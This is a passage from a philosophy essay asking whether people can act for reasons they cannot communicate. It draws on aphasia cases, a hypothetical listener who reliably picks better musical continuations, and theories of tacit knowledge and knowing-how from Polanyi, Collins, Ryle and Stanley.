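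They accept that someone could be outwardly indistinguishable from a brain-dead body and still observe and think. In their view, people need a capacity for action and communication to *manifest* thought, but not to have it. They deny, however, that others could have grounds for saying that such a person thinks without some link to observable facts, though this link need not exist at the time. The woman in the bed has such a link, because she used to speak and might recover and tell the nurse about the letters. Their objection therefore limits what her doctors can conclude about her, but does not show that she has no reasons.

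### Someone who never acquired language

Suppose instead that the woman never learned a language. Curing her paralysis would not enable her to state her reasons, so if she has any, they are a counterexample to the restored-speech reading. They are not a counterexample to the observer reading, because a nurse who sees that the woman's leg is twisted under her can explain why the woman should shift it.

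Some philosophers would deny that she acts or thinks for reasons. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, notes that philosophers who tie thought to language, as Davidson does, usually explain what they would still allow to animals and infants but rarely discuss human adults who never become speakers. Tumulty's main example is John McDowell, who holds that human experience draws on concepts, and that people acquire these largely by learning to talk. McDowell accepts that a dog sees objects and not just patches of colour, but denies that it has experience in his sense. Tumulty argues that sharing in the life of a family would not be enough to give such experience to a person who never learns its language, because McDowell requires someone who has experience to be able to make up their mind in judgements, and belonging to a human community does not guarantee that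 ability.

That is an unpalatable thing to say about a human being, as Tumulty observes, though it might still be true. The best evidence against the idea that reasoning needs language comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Varley and Siegal (2000) studied a man who could barely produce a sentence and, when given one, could not reliably tell who had done what to whom. He could still work out the likely causes of events and predict what someone with a false belief would think. Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men with similar difficulties. The men did badly with sentences whose meaning depends on word order, but they knew that swapping the numbers in a subtraction changes the answer, and they could do sums with brackets.

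Patients like these may still have some words in their heads. Brother John, a monk with epilepsy whom Lecours and Joanette studied, seems to have lost even those during his attacks. Yera Labs' *brother john* recounts that he could not speak, read, write or understand other people, and that he reported losing his inner speech too. Yet he could still reason and find his way around a town. During one attack he got a hotel room and ordered dinner by pointing at a menu he could not read. The evidence about his inner speech is weaker than the evidence about his behaviour, because he could describe his inner speech only after the attacks.

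Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) use cases of aphasia and brain scans of healthy people to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than for thought. The brain's language areas respond strongly when people read or listen, but hardly at all when they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. If people reasoned in language, one would expect these areas to respond strongly during those tasks too.

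This is strong evidence that adults can reason without using language at the time. It is weaker evidence about someone who never had a language, because the aphasic patients and Brother John had all learned to talk first and may have kept habits of thought they acquired by talking. Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language, spoken or signed, and used gestures of their own. When they held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, they were often slightly wrong for numbers above three. So some kinds of thought, such as keeping track of exact large numbers, may well depend on learning words for them. But all four held jobs and handled money, which is hard to explain if they never acted for reasons.

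A defender of the restored-speech reading could broaden it to require only that the woman could convey her reasons if someone also taught her a language. But learning a language might change the thoughts she was supposed to convey. Susan Schaller taught a first language to Ildefonso, a deaf man of 27. She has said he told her afterwards that he thought differently now and could not remember how he used to think. He could give reasons for what he did from then on, but perhaps not for what he had done before.

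### A being that never had any outward behaviour

Galen Strawson describes the most extreme version in *Mental Reality* (1994). His "weather watchers" are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground all over their planet, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs, emotions and desires. But they are physically unable to behave in any way, they have no disposition to do so, and their mental lives have no effects that anyone else could observe.

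Strawson argues against the idea that desires are dispositions to act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most widely held theory of desire. On this theory, Nora's desire for tea is her disposition to get herself some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are merely side effects. If that is right, weather watchers want nothing, and it is hard to see how they could have reasons that depend on what they want.

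Owens (2014) defends a less demanding theory, on which having a desire is a matter of being disposed to think and feel in certain ways as well as to act. A weather watcher whose thoughts keep returning to sunshine, and who cheers up when the clouds part, could then come fairly close to wanting the sun to shine. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, offers a more everyday example. A man hopes his friend is right about the chemistry of a distant planet. He has no interest in the planet and can do nothing about it, but he really wants the theory to be true, for his friend's sake. It is difficult to name anything this desire disposes him to do.

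Suppose, then, that weather watchers do have desires. A bank of cloud in the west is a reason for one of them to expect rain, and an observer could point to the cloud. But another might keep thinking about last summer because it finds the memory comforting. Nothing observable depends on this, so nobody else could find out about it. Unless the defender allows for a mind-reader, this reason is a counterexample to all four readings of communicability. It is not a counterexample to the knowability thesis, because the weather watcher knows why it is thinking about last summer.

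However, Strawson only stipulates that these creatures have minds. Nachev and Hacker hold that if an experience shows up in no report, behaviour, physiology or anything else that others can discern, nobody can assert or deny anything about it. Strawson could answer that he is describing the weather watchers, not claiming to have detected any. He could add that if a person can think for an hour without any outward sign, it is hard to say why a creature could not do so for a lifetime. But the person has a history of speech and movement that gives others some basis for judging what they might be thinking. Weather watchers have no such history, and a philosopher who doubts that a mind could exist without one will reject the example. The case of the woman in the bed is much better evidence, although it refutes less.

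A defender who accepts the example might reply, as with the paralysed woman, that a weather watcher could convey its reason if it had a mouth and a language. This reply conflicts with a principle of Strawson's, which Milligan endorses, that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning the thing that has it into an agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A heap of the same chemicals would also applaud if someone first arranged it into a person like Milligan, but the heap has no disposition to applaud. The paralysed woman is different because, on Milligan's view, paralysed people are still agents. Part of what frustrates them is that they have dispositions that never lead to action.

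### Whether such an agent can act

Whether the principle excludes weather watchers depends on whether they are already agents, which depends on whether a creature that cannot move can do anything at all.

The paralysed woman cannot shut the window. According to the Practicality Thesis, someone has a reason to do something only if they could do it for that reason, so the rain may not be a reason for *her* to shut the window. But it can still be a reason for her to listen for the nurse's footsteps, try to remember which letters are on the sill, or resolve to ask for a drawer if she recovers.

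Strawson himself thinks that very little of this is action. In *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Seli (2017) explains that Strawson recognises only two kinds of mental action, volition and "catalysis", in which people prepare their minds to receive thoughts that may or may not arrive. People do not intentionally control which decisions, judgements or ideas they come to, so coming to them is not an action. On this view, the woman can turn her mind to her letters, but her conclusion that somebody should shut the window happens to her.

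Even if Strawson is right, this difficulty is not specific to people who cannot move. The nurse does not control her conclusions either, and nobody thinks this stops her from having reasons for them. Someone who hears rain has a good reason to believe it is raining, although they cannot choose whether to believe it.

Some imagining also looks more like ordinary action. Monti's patient imagined a scene to answer a question, had to keep imagining it for some time, and could have imagined the other scene instead. If he had been able to answer by nodding, we would say that he nodded because the answer was yes, and it seems arbitrary to deny that he imagined tennis for the same reason. Strawson need not disagree, since he can say that the man's action was to start the imagining.

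If turning one's mind to something is enough for agency, weather watchers are agents too. A defender of the communicability thesis can then say, consistently with Strawson's principle, that weather watchers could explain themselves if they had mouths and a language. But with a suitable body and language, *any* thinker could convey any reason that words can express. A communicability thesis that relies on this hypothetical ability therefore excludes only reasons that no words could express, whether or not the agent can actually speak.

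## Can someone pick the right music for reasons they cannot state?

A pianist plays the opening of an unfinished piece to a man who has never studied music, then plays two possible continuations and asks which is better. He says "that one," choosing the same continuation as a panel of trained musicians who had already compared the two. The pianist repeats this with other pieces, and the man keeps agreeing with the panel. When she asks why he prefers the continuations he picks, he only repeats "that one."

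No philosopher seems to have published the composer-picker example, but a related ability is familiar. Some people can hear an unknown piece on the radio and recognise it as Brahms without knowing how. Dienes and Longuet-Higgins (2004), in *Can musical transformations be implicitly learned?*, mention this ability as an apparent sign that people learn musical styles without being able to say what they have learned.

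Whether the radio listener is right depends on whether Brahms wrote the piece, but it is less clear what makes the composer-picker right. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, argues that a reason for one judgement is always a reason against any incompatible judgement, but that a reason for one action need not be a reason against an incompatible action. Evidence that Brahms wrote the piece is evidence that Schumann did not, but a lovely melody in one continuation does not count against the other, which may have one too. The panel's verdict is only evidence that one continuation is better, and if the panel is split there may be no right answer.

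### What a high score rules out

Suppose the man hears 100 pairs and agrees with the panel on 80. If he were guessing, he would have an independent one in two chance of agreeing on each pair. The chance of agreeing on exactly *k* pairs is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 100, divided by 2 to the power of 100. Adding this up for every *k* from 80 to 100 gives about 0.00000000056, so a guesser would do at least this well about once in 1.8 billion series.

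Even if the pianist had tested a million guessers and reported only the best result, the chance that any of them reached 80 would be only about one in 1,800. A score of 60 would be much less impressive, because about 28 in every thousand guessers score at least that high.

The calculation assumes that the pianist tosses a coin to decide which continuation to play first. If she always played the better one second, a man who always chose the second one would score 100.

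So he is not guessing, but he may not be responding to what makes a continuation right. He may be responding to how the pianist plays, since the pianist knows which continuation the panel preferred and may play it with more conviction. Or he may remember all these pieces and the panel's verdicts from before. In that case he is no better than a look-up table that lists the 100 pairs with the right answer beside each. The table would get full marks because somebody had written the answers down, and nothing about the music would explain its answers.

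To find out more, the pianist has to change the music. Suppose one continuation is right because the bass finally reaches the home note, the note on which the piece can come to rest, after avoiding it since the opening. She can change only the bass, so that it stops just short of the home note. If the man was responding to the arrival, he should lose his preference after this change, but keep it if she instead changes a trill in the right hand. She can also move both continuations into another key or give them to a string quartet. The bass still reaches the home note, so he should still prefer the same continuation.

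She can then test him on a style in which such an arrival would be dull. If he still chooses it, he resembles Geri, the bomb disposer who would cut the blue wire on any bomb. But his choice would prove little if he didn't understand the new style, since an excellent judge of Haydn may have no idea what makes a good piece of Javanese gamelan.

The look-up table passes only the original test, because it has no entries for the altered versions. Someone could add entries for other keys and instruments, and a big enough table would pass any test its maker knew about beforehand. So the pianist needs to invent her variations after the table is finished, or after the man has finished listening.

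If he passes all these tests, his choices are reasons-responsive, but that doesn't settle whether he chooses *for* those reasons. On the account that Blake-Turner sets out, people who act for a reason can usually cite it, and he cannot cite the arrival of the bass. But if the pianist plays him the rest of the piece, and it turns out to need a bass that stays unsettled for longer, he will change his mind. So he still drops a consideration when it proves irrelevant, which improves his choices more than being able to cite it would.

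He can also state *a* reason. According to Bridges, giving the reason for which someone acts means saying what they are trying to achieve, and the composer-picker can truthfully say that he is trying to make the piece good. But he cannot say why this continuation makes it good. There is still a reason to prefer one continuation, whereas the woman who chose *Casablanca* over tennis may have had no reason for her preference.

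### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser use "picking" to mean selecting among options when one has no reason to prefer any of them to the others. A shopper who wants a tin of tomato soup and faces a shelf of identical tins has a reason to take one but no reason to take any particular one, so she would not mind if somebody swapped her tin for the one beside it. The composer is a chooser in their terms, because he would mind if somebody swapped his continuation for another.

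He may still pick some of the time rather than guess. If he hears a difference in 60 of the 100 pairs and guesses at the other 40, he will get about 20 of the guesses right and score about 80. He would also score about 80 if he had a faint, unreliable sense of which was better in every pair. The pianist can tell these cases apart by playing him the same pairs a year later, when he has forgotten his answers. If he hears a difference in 60 pairs and guesses at the rest, he should repeat about 80 of his answers. If he has a faint sense of every pair, he should repeat only about 68. If he repeats all 100, he was not guessing, and he disagrees with the panel on 20 pairs.

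Composers probably often pick one option without having more reason to choose it than another. Raz holds that in a normal choice, reasons support several options, none more than the others. If this is true of what to cook for dinner, it is presumably also true of how to continue a sonata. A composer who cannot say why she wrote one bar rather than another may therefore have had no reason to prefer it.

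### Learning a rule that nobody names

Someone without musical training may well be able to hear a bass line return to its home note. Tillmann and Bigand (2004), in *The Relative Importance of Local and Global Structures in Music Perception*, explain that Western listeners become sensitive to the regularities of tonal music just by hearing it, and that untrained listeners behave like trained ones in experiments that test this knowledge indirectly.

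Dienes and Longuet-Higgins asked whether people could also learn a rule that is much harder to hear. They took the rule from serialism, a method of composing that Arnold Schoenberg introduced around 1920. A serialist composer puts the twelve notes of the chromatic scale in a fixed order and builds the piece from this row and certain transformations of it. One transformation is transposition, which moves every note by the same interval.

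If the semitones are numbered from 0 for C to 11 for B, adding 6 to each note of a tune, and subtracting 12 from any result above 11, transposes it by six semitones. In one of the experimenters' examples, the notes 7, 8, 4, 6, 3, 5 become 1, 2, 10, 0, 9, 11. The experimenters kept every note within a single octave, which disguises the tune because the original falls from its second note to its third (8 to 4), while the transposed version rises (2 to 10).

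Participants heard 40 six-note themes, each followed by a six-note reply. The experimenters told them that music students had composed these by following their artistic intuitions, and asked them to rate each pair from very bad to very good. In fact, every reply was the theme transposed by six semitones. The participants then heard 48 new pairs. Half had transposed replies, and half had replies that were the theme backwards and upside down. Participants had to say which of these pairs were also by the students, and how confident they were, from 50% for a guess to 100%.

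The 22 students who knew nothing about serialism got exactly half right. The other ten participants had studied or taught contemporary music. When asked by email how they would divide the airtime of their perfect radio station, all ten gave serialist music at least a tenth. They averaged 27 right out of 48 (56.3%). About one guesser in four would score at least 27, so a single score of 27 is weak evidence of skill, but an average of 27 across ten people is unlikely to be luck (*p* = 0.006).

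None of the ten mentioned transposition afterwards. They said vaguely that they had gone by intuition. They were right about 60% of the time when they believed they were guessing, and no more accurate when they felt sure.

To check whether people who enjoy serialism just like transposed replies, the experimenters trained 14 enthusiasts from another music school on the backwards and upside-down replies and gave them the same test. This group chose the transposed replies only 48.1% of the time, so what people had heard in training mattered.

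These ten listeners are the closest real counterpart to the composer-picker, but they scored much lower than he does. Their task was also different, since they had to tell genuine pairs from fakes, not judge which replies were better. They did not know that they knew anything, whereas the composer-picker is confident but cannot say what his confidence is based on.

It is also unclear what the listeners were responding to. Short runs of notes and intervals were about equally common in both kinds of pair, and transposition still predicted the listeners' answers after the experimenters controlled for the most telling fragments. But Dienes and Longuet-Higgins admit that experienced listeners might have memorised a vast number of sequences, or might have learned that certain intervals in the theme go with certain intervals in the reply. They propose training people on some notes and intervals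 and testing them on others, much as the pianist changes the key, but they did not run this test. Twelve novices who were given the training tape to play at home up to five times still scored only 51.7%, no better than chance.

The experimenters also tested Philip Fine, a singer of contemporary music, who knew that he was listening for serialist transformations. With transposition, he was right 91% of the time when the notes stayed within one octave. He could explain his method, which was to hum the first three notes of each half and compare them. Yet in the 50 trials where he said he was only guessing, he was right 62% of the time. So a listener who can explain his method well may also be relying on something the explanation leaves out. In Fine's case, it may have been something simpler than the transformations, since the frequency of certain intervals predicted his guesses almost as well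 as the transformations did.

### Musicians without words

Professional composers sometimes talk like the composer-picker. Pohjannoro (2021), in *Mind the body*, followed an anonymous Finnish composer as he wrote a percussion quartet. In a later interview, the composer compared waiting for an idea to watching a bird in a bush, and said that "when it comes, one knows: that's it". Pohjannoro also quotes the composer Philippe Leroux, who was sure he would feel immediately if a section threatened to unbalance his piece, but gave no argument for this.

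However, the anonymous composer had much more to say when Pohjannoro pointed to a place in the manuscript and asked what he had done there. He explained that two events at the end of one section were so alike that he needed another short one between them, because otherwise the music just ended. While explaining this, he suddenly saw that the whole section had a two-part form that repeated with variations. It is hard to tell whether this form had guided him as he wrote or whether he discovered it afterwards, as any good listener might.

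After a severe stroke in October 1959, the Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin lost most of his ability to explain anything. *Aphasia in a Composer* (Luria, Tsvetkova and Futer, 1965) reports that he struggled to understand speech and could not finish a sentence. When asked to repeat that the moon was shining, the house was burning and the dog was barking, he repeated the first part and gave up at the second. He once tried to explain what an oratorio is, but said only "I have thoughts" and then that it was too difficult.

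Yet between the stroke and his death in 1963, Shebalin finished several works and wrote new ones, including a fifth symphony and a ninth string quartet. He also listened to, analysed and corrected his pupils' compositions. Shostakovich called the symphony the creation of a great master. He knew that Shebalin was ill, which may have influenced his praise, but leading musicians also performed and recorded the late works.

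Shebalin shows that a composer can keep making good choices after losing most of his ability to explain them. He is weaker evidence that someone could make such choices without ever having been able to explain them. He had taught composition for years before the stroke, and he could still read and, to some extent, write. If his speech had come back, he could probably have said a good deal about his symphony. In this respect he is more like the paralysed woman than the composer-picker.

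According to *Maurice Ravel's neurologic disease* (2018), Ravel's illness left him unable to speak, read, write or carry out complex movements. He could still judge works of art, but found it harder and harder to put his judgements into words. Nobody established what was wrong with him, and *Expressive amusia and aphasia* notes that later diagnoses rely largely on one neurologist's observations. If those observations were right, Ravel came to resemble someone who can pick the right music without being able to say why, except that he had once been able to explain his choices.

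*Disabled Musicians Make Music With Their Minds* (Scharping, 2016) describes the Paramusical Ensemble, whose four members cannot speak or walk but select music for others to play. Each member wears a cap that records the brain's electrical activity and looks at a screen showing four short passages, each with its own pattern of flashing lights. When a member concentrates on one pattern, the computer detects the matching activity in the visual part of the brain and sends that passage to a string player, who performs it. One member, Rosemary Johnson, was a violinist with the Welsh National Opera orchestra before a car accident. Eduardo Reck Miranda, who composed the passages and helped to design the system, says that she reads music very well and can make "a very informed choice".

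Johnson's training makes this plausible, but the performances do not show it. Miranda wrote all four passages for the same piece, and presumably none of them would have sounded wrong. Scharping reports no comparison between the selected and rejected passages, so some selections may have been picking in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense, which means selecting without a preference. The equipment also shows the string player which passage to play but not why it was selected. If the screen showed letters instead of passages, Johnson could perhaps spell out her reasons, but the composer-picker could still only indicate which passage to play.

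### Whether pointing gives a reason

In *Music Discomposed*, the philosopher Stanley Cavell suggests that everyone who talks about music is sometimes unable to state their reasons. Critics ask why Beethoven put a bar of rest in the last line of a bagatelle, and they answer by getting other people to hear something. Sometimes a critic can only point to the passage and insist that you have to hear it. "But for that to communicate, you have to see it too," Cavell writes. He thinks such knowledge is a burden, because someone who cannot tell others what they know may begin to doubt that they know it.

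Ebels-Duggan (2017), in *Beyond Words*, argues that people often have good reasons that nobody could fully state. One student believes that Shakespeare is a great writer because his name is on a list of great writers, while another believes it because he has read the plays and seen how good they are. The second student has better grounds but may be unable to state them. An expert teacher can say more, but no description would give the first student what the second one has. Ebels-Duggan argues that if sentences could fully capture the reasons, the teacher could simply pass them on.

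Perhaps, contrary to the last step, the teacher can state all the reasons but cannot pass on the experience of appreciating them. If the pianist says that the bass returns to the tonic after a long delay, she may have given the whole reason why the continuation is right, even though a student who has not heard it will remain unmoved. Ebels-Duggan could reply that the same sentence is true of many tedious pieces, so a student who has only the sentence does not yet know why *this* delay is worth the wait. The pianist could add detail, but it is hard to be confident that any amount would rule out every tedious piece.

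Ebels-Duggan's account fits the composer-picker only if he hears something good in the continuation he chooses. Another man might feel nothing and just find himself saying "that one", as the serialist enthusiasts did when they thought they were guessing. Ebels-Duggan wants people to be able to tell, at least to some degree, whether their experience justifies what they value, and this man could not. He could learn from his test results that he is reliable, but then he would trust his choices because of the results, not because of the music.

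Even if the composer-picker does hear something, pointing to a continuation does not show the pianist what he hears. He could show her without extra words if he could alter the music himself. For example, he could take the continuation he rejected, move its last bass note to the home note, play it again and nod. That would show her what was missing. Shebalin presumably did something similar when he corrected his pupils' scores.

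If the composer-picker cannot play or write music, the pianist can make the changes for him, like an optician who swaps lenses and asks which one makes the letters clearer. The patient does not know what is wrong with their eyes, but after enough answers the optician can write a prescription. The pianist might work out that this man cares about where the bass is going, and then put his reason into words. If Ebels-Duggan is right, the pianist's description will always leave something out. It may still capture much of what guides him, particularly if, as Tillmann and Bigand report, listeners seem to have great difficulty with large-scale musical structure. Most of what he responds to would then lie within a few bars, where the pianist can easily change one thing at a time.

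She can also tell him what she has found. If he says that this is exactly what he was hearing, that would suggest he lacked only the words. If he says he will take her word for it, like a cyclist reading about countersteering, that would suggest he never had access to his reason. People readily agree with any explanation that sounds sensible, so she should first offer him a few false ones.

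## Is a skill that cannot be put into words a kind of knowledge?

The composer-picker knows, and can say, that one continuation is better than another, but he cannot say what makes it better. He may know this too and lack the words, or he may just have a reliable ear, as a thermometer can be reliable without knowing anything.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that people who cannot explain what they do have not mastered a craft and have only a knack, however reliable they are. Julia Annas has defended a version of this requirement, but most twentieth-century philosophers of skill rejected it. They thought that people could be skilled without being able to explain what they do, but disagreed about whether what guides such people is knowledge of facts, another kind of knowledge, or not knowledge at all.

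### Attending and relying

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, held that we know more than we can tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with the example of cyclists who cannot describe how they steer. They must still know how to coordinate the small movements that make up riding, so they know something that they cannot tell.

Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A blind man learning to use a stick feels it jerk against his palm. With practice he stops attending to the jerks and feels the tip of the stick touching the kerb. Polanyi calls his awareness of the kerb "focal" and his awareness of the jerks, which he relies on to feel the kerb, "subsidiary". He argues that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. If you say "table" twenty times while attending to your lips and tongue, the word loses its meaning.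 Polanyi notes in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) that pianists who concentrate on their fingers may similarly find that they can no longer play.

People also recognise faces without being able to say how. Polanyi points out that any description of a friend's face would fit millions of other people, yet we could tell the friend from them at a glance. The composer-picker may likewise attend to a whole continuation while relying on the bass.

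This may explain why pianists cannot describe what their fingers are doing while they play well, but not why they cannot describe it afterwards. In an experiment that Polanyi cites, Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of these with an electric shock. People came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but could not say which ones they were. Yet Polanyi says that people could easily observe such clues once someone had identified them. He also accepts that motion studies can reveal some of the movements in a skill, but replies that people knew how to make these movements before anyone described them. That is true, but it shows only that people know things they cannot *yet* put into words.

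In *Tacit knowledge second stab*, Thornton (2020) doubts Polanyi's further assumption that we always recognise a thing by relying on something else. Polanyi's example is picking out his own raincoat from among twenty others. Thornton replies that Polanyi may recognise it by attending to the sleeve and shoulder, and lack only a tailor's vocabulary to describe them. If so, the listener who picks out the composer may be consciously attending to the bass without having a name for what he hears.

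Polanyi is more convincing when he argues that a correct description may be useless. To recover from a lean, a cyclist has to steer towards it along a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the angle of the lean. At twice the speed, the same lean requires a curve with four times the radius. Nobody can learn to ride by memorising this rule. A rider also has to know how to apply it, and Polanyi thinks this knowledge is always tacit.

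### What could be made explicit

The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge too mysterious. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides it into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. One laboratory may be keeping a secret from another, or may not realise what its visitors need to know. Somatic tacit knowledge, in Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book, covers what our bodies can do but we cannot explain how to do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on the shared life of a social group. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

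Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He sees no foreseeable way to do this with collective knowledge, because nobody has a scientific explanation of social life, though he does not rule one out.

Most skills involve all three. A teacher could tell the composer-picker in a minute what musicians call the home note, and a scientist might one day describe how his ear and brain follow a bass line. But whether a long delay is worth the wait depends partly on a musical tradition, and perhaps nobody can write down everything its listeners have picked up.

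Collins sees no puzzle in calling any of this knowledge, since someone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one. But he does not think ability alone is quite enough. He denies that animals have knowledge, however much they can do, because they do not share our social life.

### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argues that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts. He is arguing against "intellectualists", who believe that people act intelligently only when they are guided by thinking about a rule or principle. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them by heart and still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. An extra maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to apply that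 one too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* discusses several versions of the argument. One of them runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who does something intelligently uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use their knowledge of a fact, people must first consider that fact.
4. Considering a fact is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly.
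5. So before people can act intelligently, they must intelligently consider a fact, and before that they must intelligently consider another fact about how to consider the first one, and so on forever.

Nobody could ever begin to act intelligently on these terms. Ryle compares this to a world in which nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

Carl Ginet rejected the third premise. When you leave a room, you use your knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, usually without thinking about the knob. His objection seems right, and it stops the regress in its original form.

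Brian Weatherson revives the argument without this premise. Drivers who remember to check their blind spot use what they know intelligently, even if they never decided to think about it. If intelligence always comes from knowing facts, using those facts intelligently seems to require knowing further facts. Stanley replies that the argument would count equally against Ryle, because if people need a further skill to use their knowledge of facts, they presumably also need one to use their skills. Ryle could answer that people who have a skill can already perform, so they need nothing more to apply it. But an intellectualist can say something similar about facts, since part of knowing that the knob opens the door is being ready to turn it.

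Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that this debate misses Ryle's main point. Ryle wanted to explain what makes an action intelligent, and denied that an action gets its intelligence from an earlier act of thinking. His argument on this point is strong, and it means that the composer-picker can choose intelligently without first going over a principle of harmony in his head.

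Ryle says, however, that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and so to state the reasons for what they do. He does not require the skilled person to give the explanation, so his view fits the reading on which a reason is communicable if a better-informed observer could convey it.

### Knowing a fact in a practical way

In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a version of intellectualism that does not require thinking before acting, as Ryle had supposed intellectualism must. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim.

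This seems too easy. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truthfully tells you that this is a way you could swim too. You now know that fact, but you might still be unable to swim.

Stanley and Williamson reply that it matters how you think of the fact. Someone may know that Peter Parker is in the room without knowing that Spider-Man is, although they are the same man. Philosophers say that this person thinks of the man under one "mode of presentation" but not another. You think of the stroke as what the woman in the pool is doing, while she thinks of it under a *practical* mode of presentation, the way of thinking that guides her when she swims.

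Critics complain that this explains skill by assuming it. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing a practical mode of presentation to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the machine can already carry out. On this account, swimmers represent the stroke practically if they break it down into movements they can already make and combine. Robertson and Hutto (2023), in *Against intellectualism about skill*, object to Pavese's later proposal that the representations controlling bodily movement serve as practical modes of presentation, and argue that intellectualism is not needed to explain skilled performance anyway.

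Pavese's comparison answers the complaint that practical modes of presentation are obscure. But it also brings the two sides closer, because both now agree that a swimmer has an ability that the person on the poolside lacks. They disagree about whether having this ability is part of knowing a fact.

Intellectualism does not imply that skilled people can explain what they do. Jerry Fodor, who defended a form of intellectualism in 1968, pointed out that explaining is a separate skill. Dogs and small children know how to do many things without being able to explain them. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, add the example of a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers. He cannot describe his method, but he can swing his fists at a left-hander and say, "This is how you fight a southpaw."

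It is unclear whether the boxer has put his knowledge into words. If he has, then the composer-picker does the same whenever he says "that one". If he has not, then some ordinary knowledge of facts cannot be put into words either. For example, someone who sees the edge of a mysterious object knows that *this* is partly hidden, but may have no other way to say what "this" is. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that a person can know a fact without being able to state it.

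This is a good argument, but it does not show that the boxer knows why his method works. Someone can know that *this* is how to fight a left-hander without knowing why it works. Similarly, the composer-picker may know that this is how the piece should continue without knowing that the bass is the reason.

### What practice could not teach H.M.

The best-known evidence that skill does not depend on knowing facts comes from the patient H.M., whom an operation for epilepsy had left unable to form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember doing the task before.

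Stanley and Krakauer point out that he also needed instructions each day. Shumita Roy and Norman Park found the same when they taught patients with amnesia to use unfamiliar tools. The patients' movements improved over several days, but only because someone explained every day what the tools were for and how to use them. Someone who had to be told before every match what a racket is would not be a skilled tennis player.

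Stanley and Krakauer therefore divide skill into two parts. Practice makes movements smoother and more precise, and they accept that this improvement may not be knowledge. But a skilled person also has to select the right action, and they argue that this depends on knowing facts. Archers know that they can begin a shot by fitting an arrow to the bow. Tennis players use facts about where their opponent is standing when switching to a drop shot.

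The archer example does not prove much, because beginners also know where the arrow goes. The drop shot is better evidence, since experts choose their shots better than beginners do. But a follower of Ryle can still say that the facts are about the opponent, and that knowing how to respond to them is something else.

Stanley and Krakauer distinguish skill from sharp perception partly by asking whether the person can make mistakes on purpose, a test they take from Aristotle. Professional wine tasters can deliberately give a wrong verdict, but people with normal eyesight cannot decide to see a brown table as green. The composer-picker passes this test because he can deliberately point to the worse continuation. But to do this he only needs to judge which continuation is better, and he need not know anything about the bass.

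### One project or many

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a more demanding test, that a genuine belief can serve many different projects. A man who believes that a certain food is poisonous may refuse to eat it, hide it from his children or put it in an enemy's soup, depending on what he wants and what else he believes. A rat that once became ill after eating the same food may only avoid it, and Evans thought that whatever makes the rat do so serves just that one project.

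People can understand sentences they have never heard before. They seem to follow rules for combining the meanings of words, but few of them could state these rules. Evans held that the states behind this ability serve only speaking and understanding a language, and do not combine with the speaker's beliefs in inference. He called these states "tacit knowledge" and denied that they were beliefs. Polanyi used "tacit" more broadly, so it is clearer to call Evans's states inferentially isolated.

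Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, describes implicit knowledge as a middle category between these states and knowledge that people can express. People cannot put implicit knowledge into words but can still use it in their reasoning. Crispin Wright imagined small children who learn to play chess before they can talk. They play well in positions they have never seen, object to illegal moves, and show each other what is allowed. Waights Hickman argues that such children know the rules, because that knowledge makes sense of their moves and explains how they cope with new positions.

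The same may be true of ordinary speakers. "Young boys and girls like cats" can mean that the girls are young too, or leave their age open. People who notice this may pause after "boys" to make one meaning clearer. Whether they pause depends on what they want to say and what they think the listener will assume. So they are using both their grasp of how the words combine and their other beliefs and desires, although few could state the principle involved.

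Waights Hickman accepts that speakers use this knowledge only in language, but replies that some knowledge is naturally useful for only one activity. For example, someone who implicitly knows how to force checkmate with two bishops will probably use this knowledge only in chess. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the test less precise, because almost any activity contains many smaller projects, so some states will probably be borderline.

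Waights Hickman calls these states knowledge, and not just information, because of the view that a fact can be someone's reason for acting only if they know it. In an example from Jennifer Hornsby, Edmund asks his mother whether the ice on a pond is thick enough to skate on. She thinks it is, but lies and says it is too thin. By chance, it really is too thin. Edmund stays off the ice, but he is not responding to the fact that it is too thin, because he does not know this fact. If the view is right, a composer-picker who chooses a continuation *because the bass reaches the home note* must know that it does.

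### Testing the composer-picker

The composer-picker's verdicts easily pass Evans's test. Once he knows that one continuation is better, he can bet on it, recommend it to a friend or deliberately choose the other. It is harder to say whether what produces the verdicts also passes.

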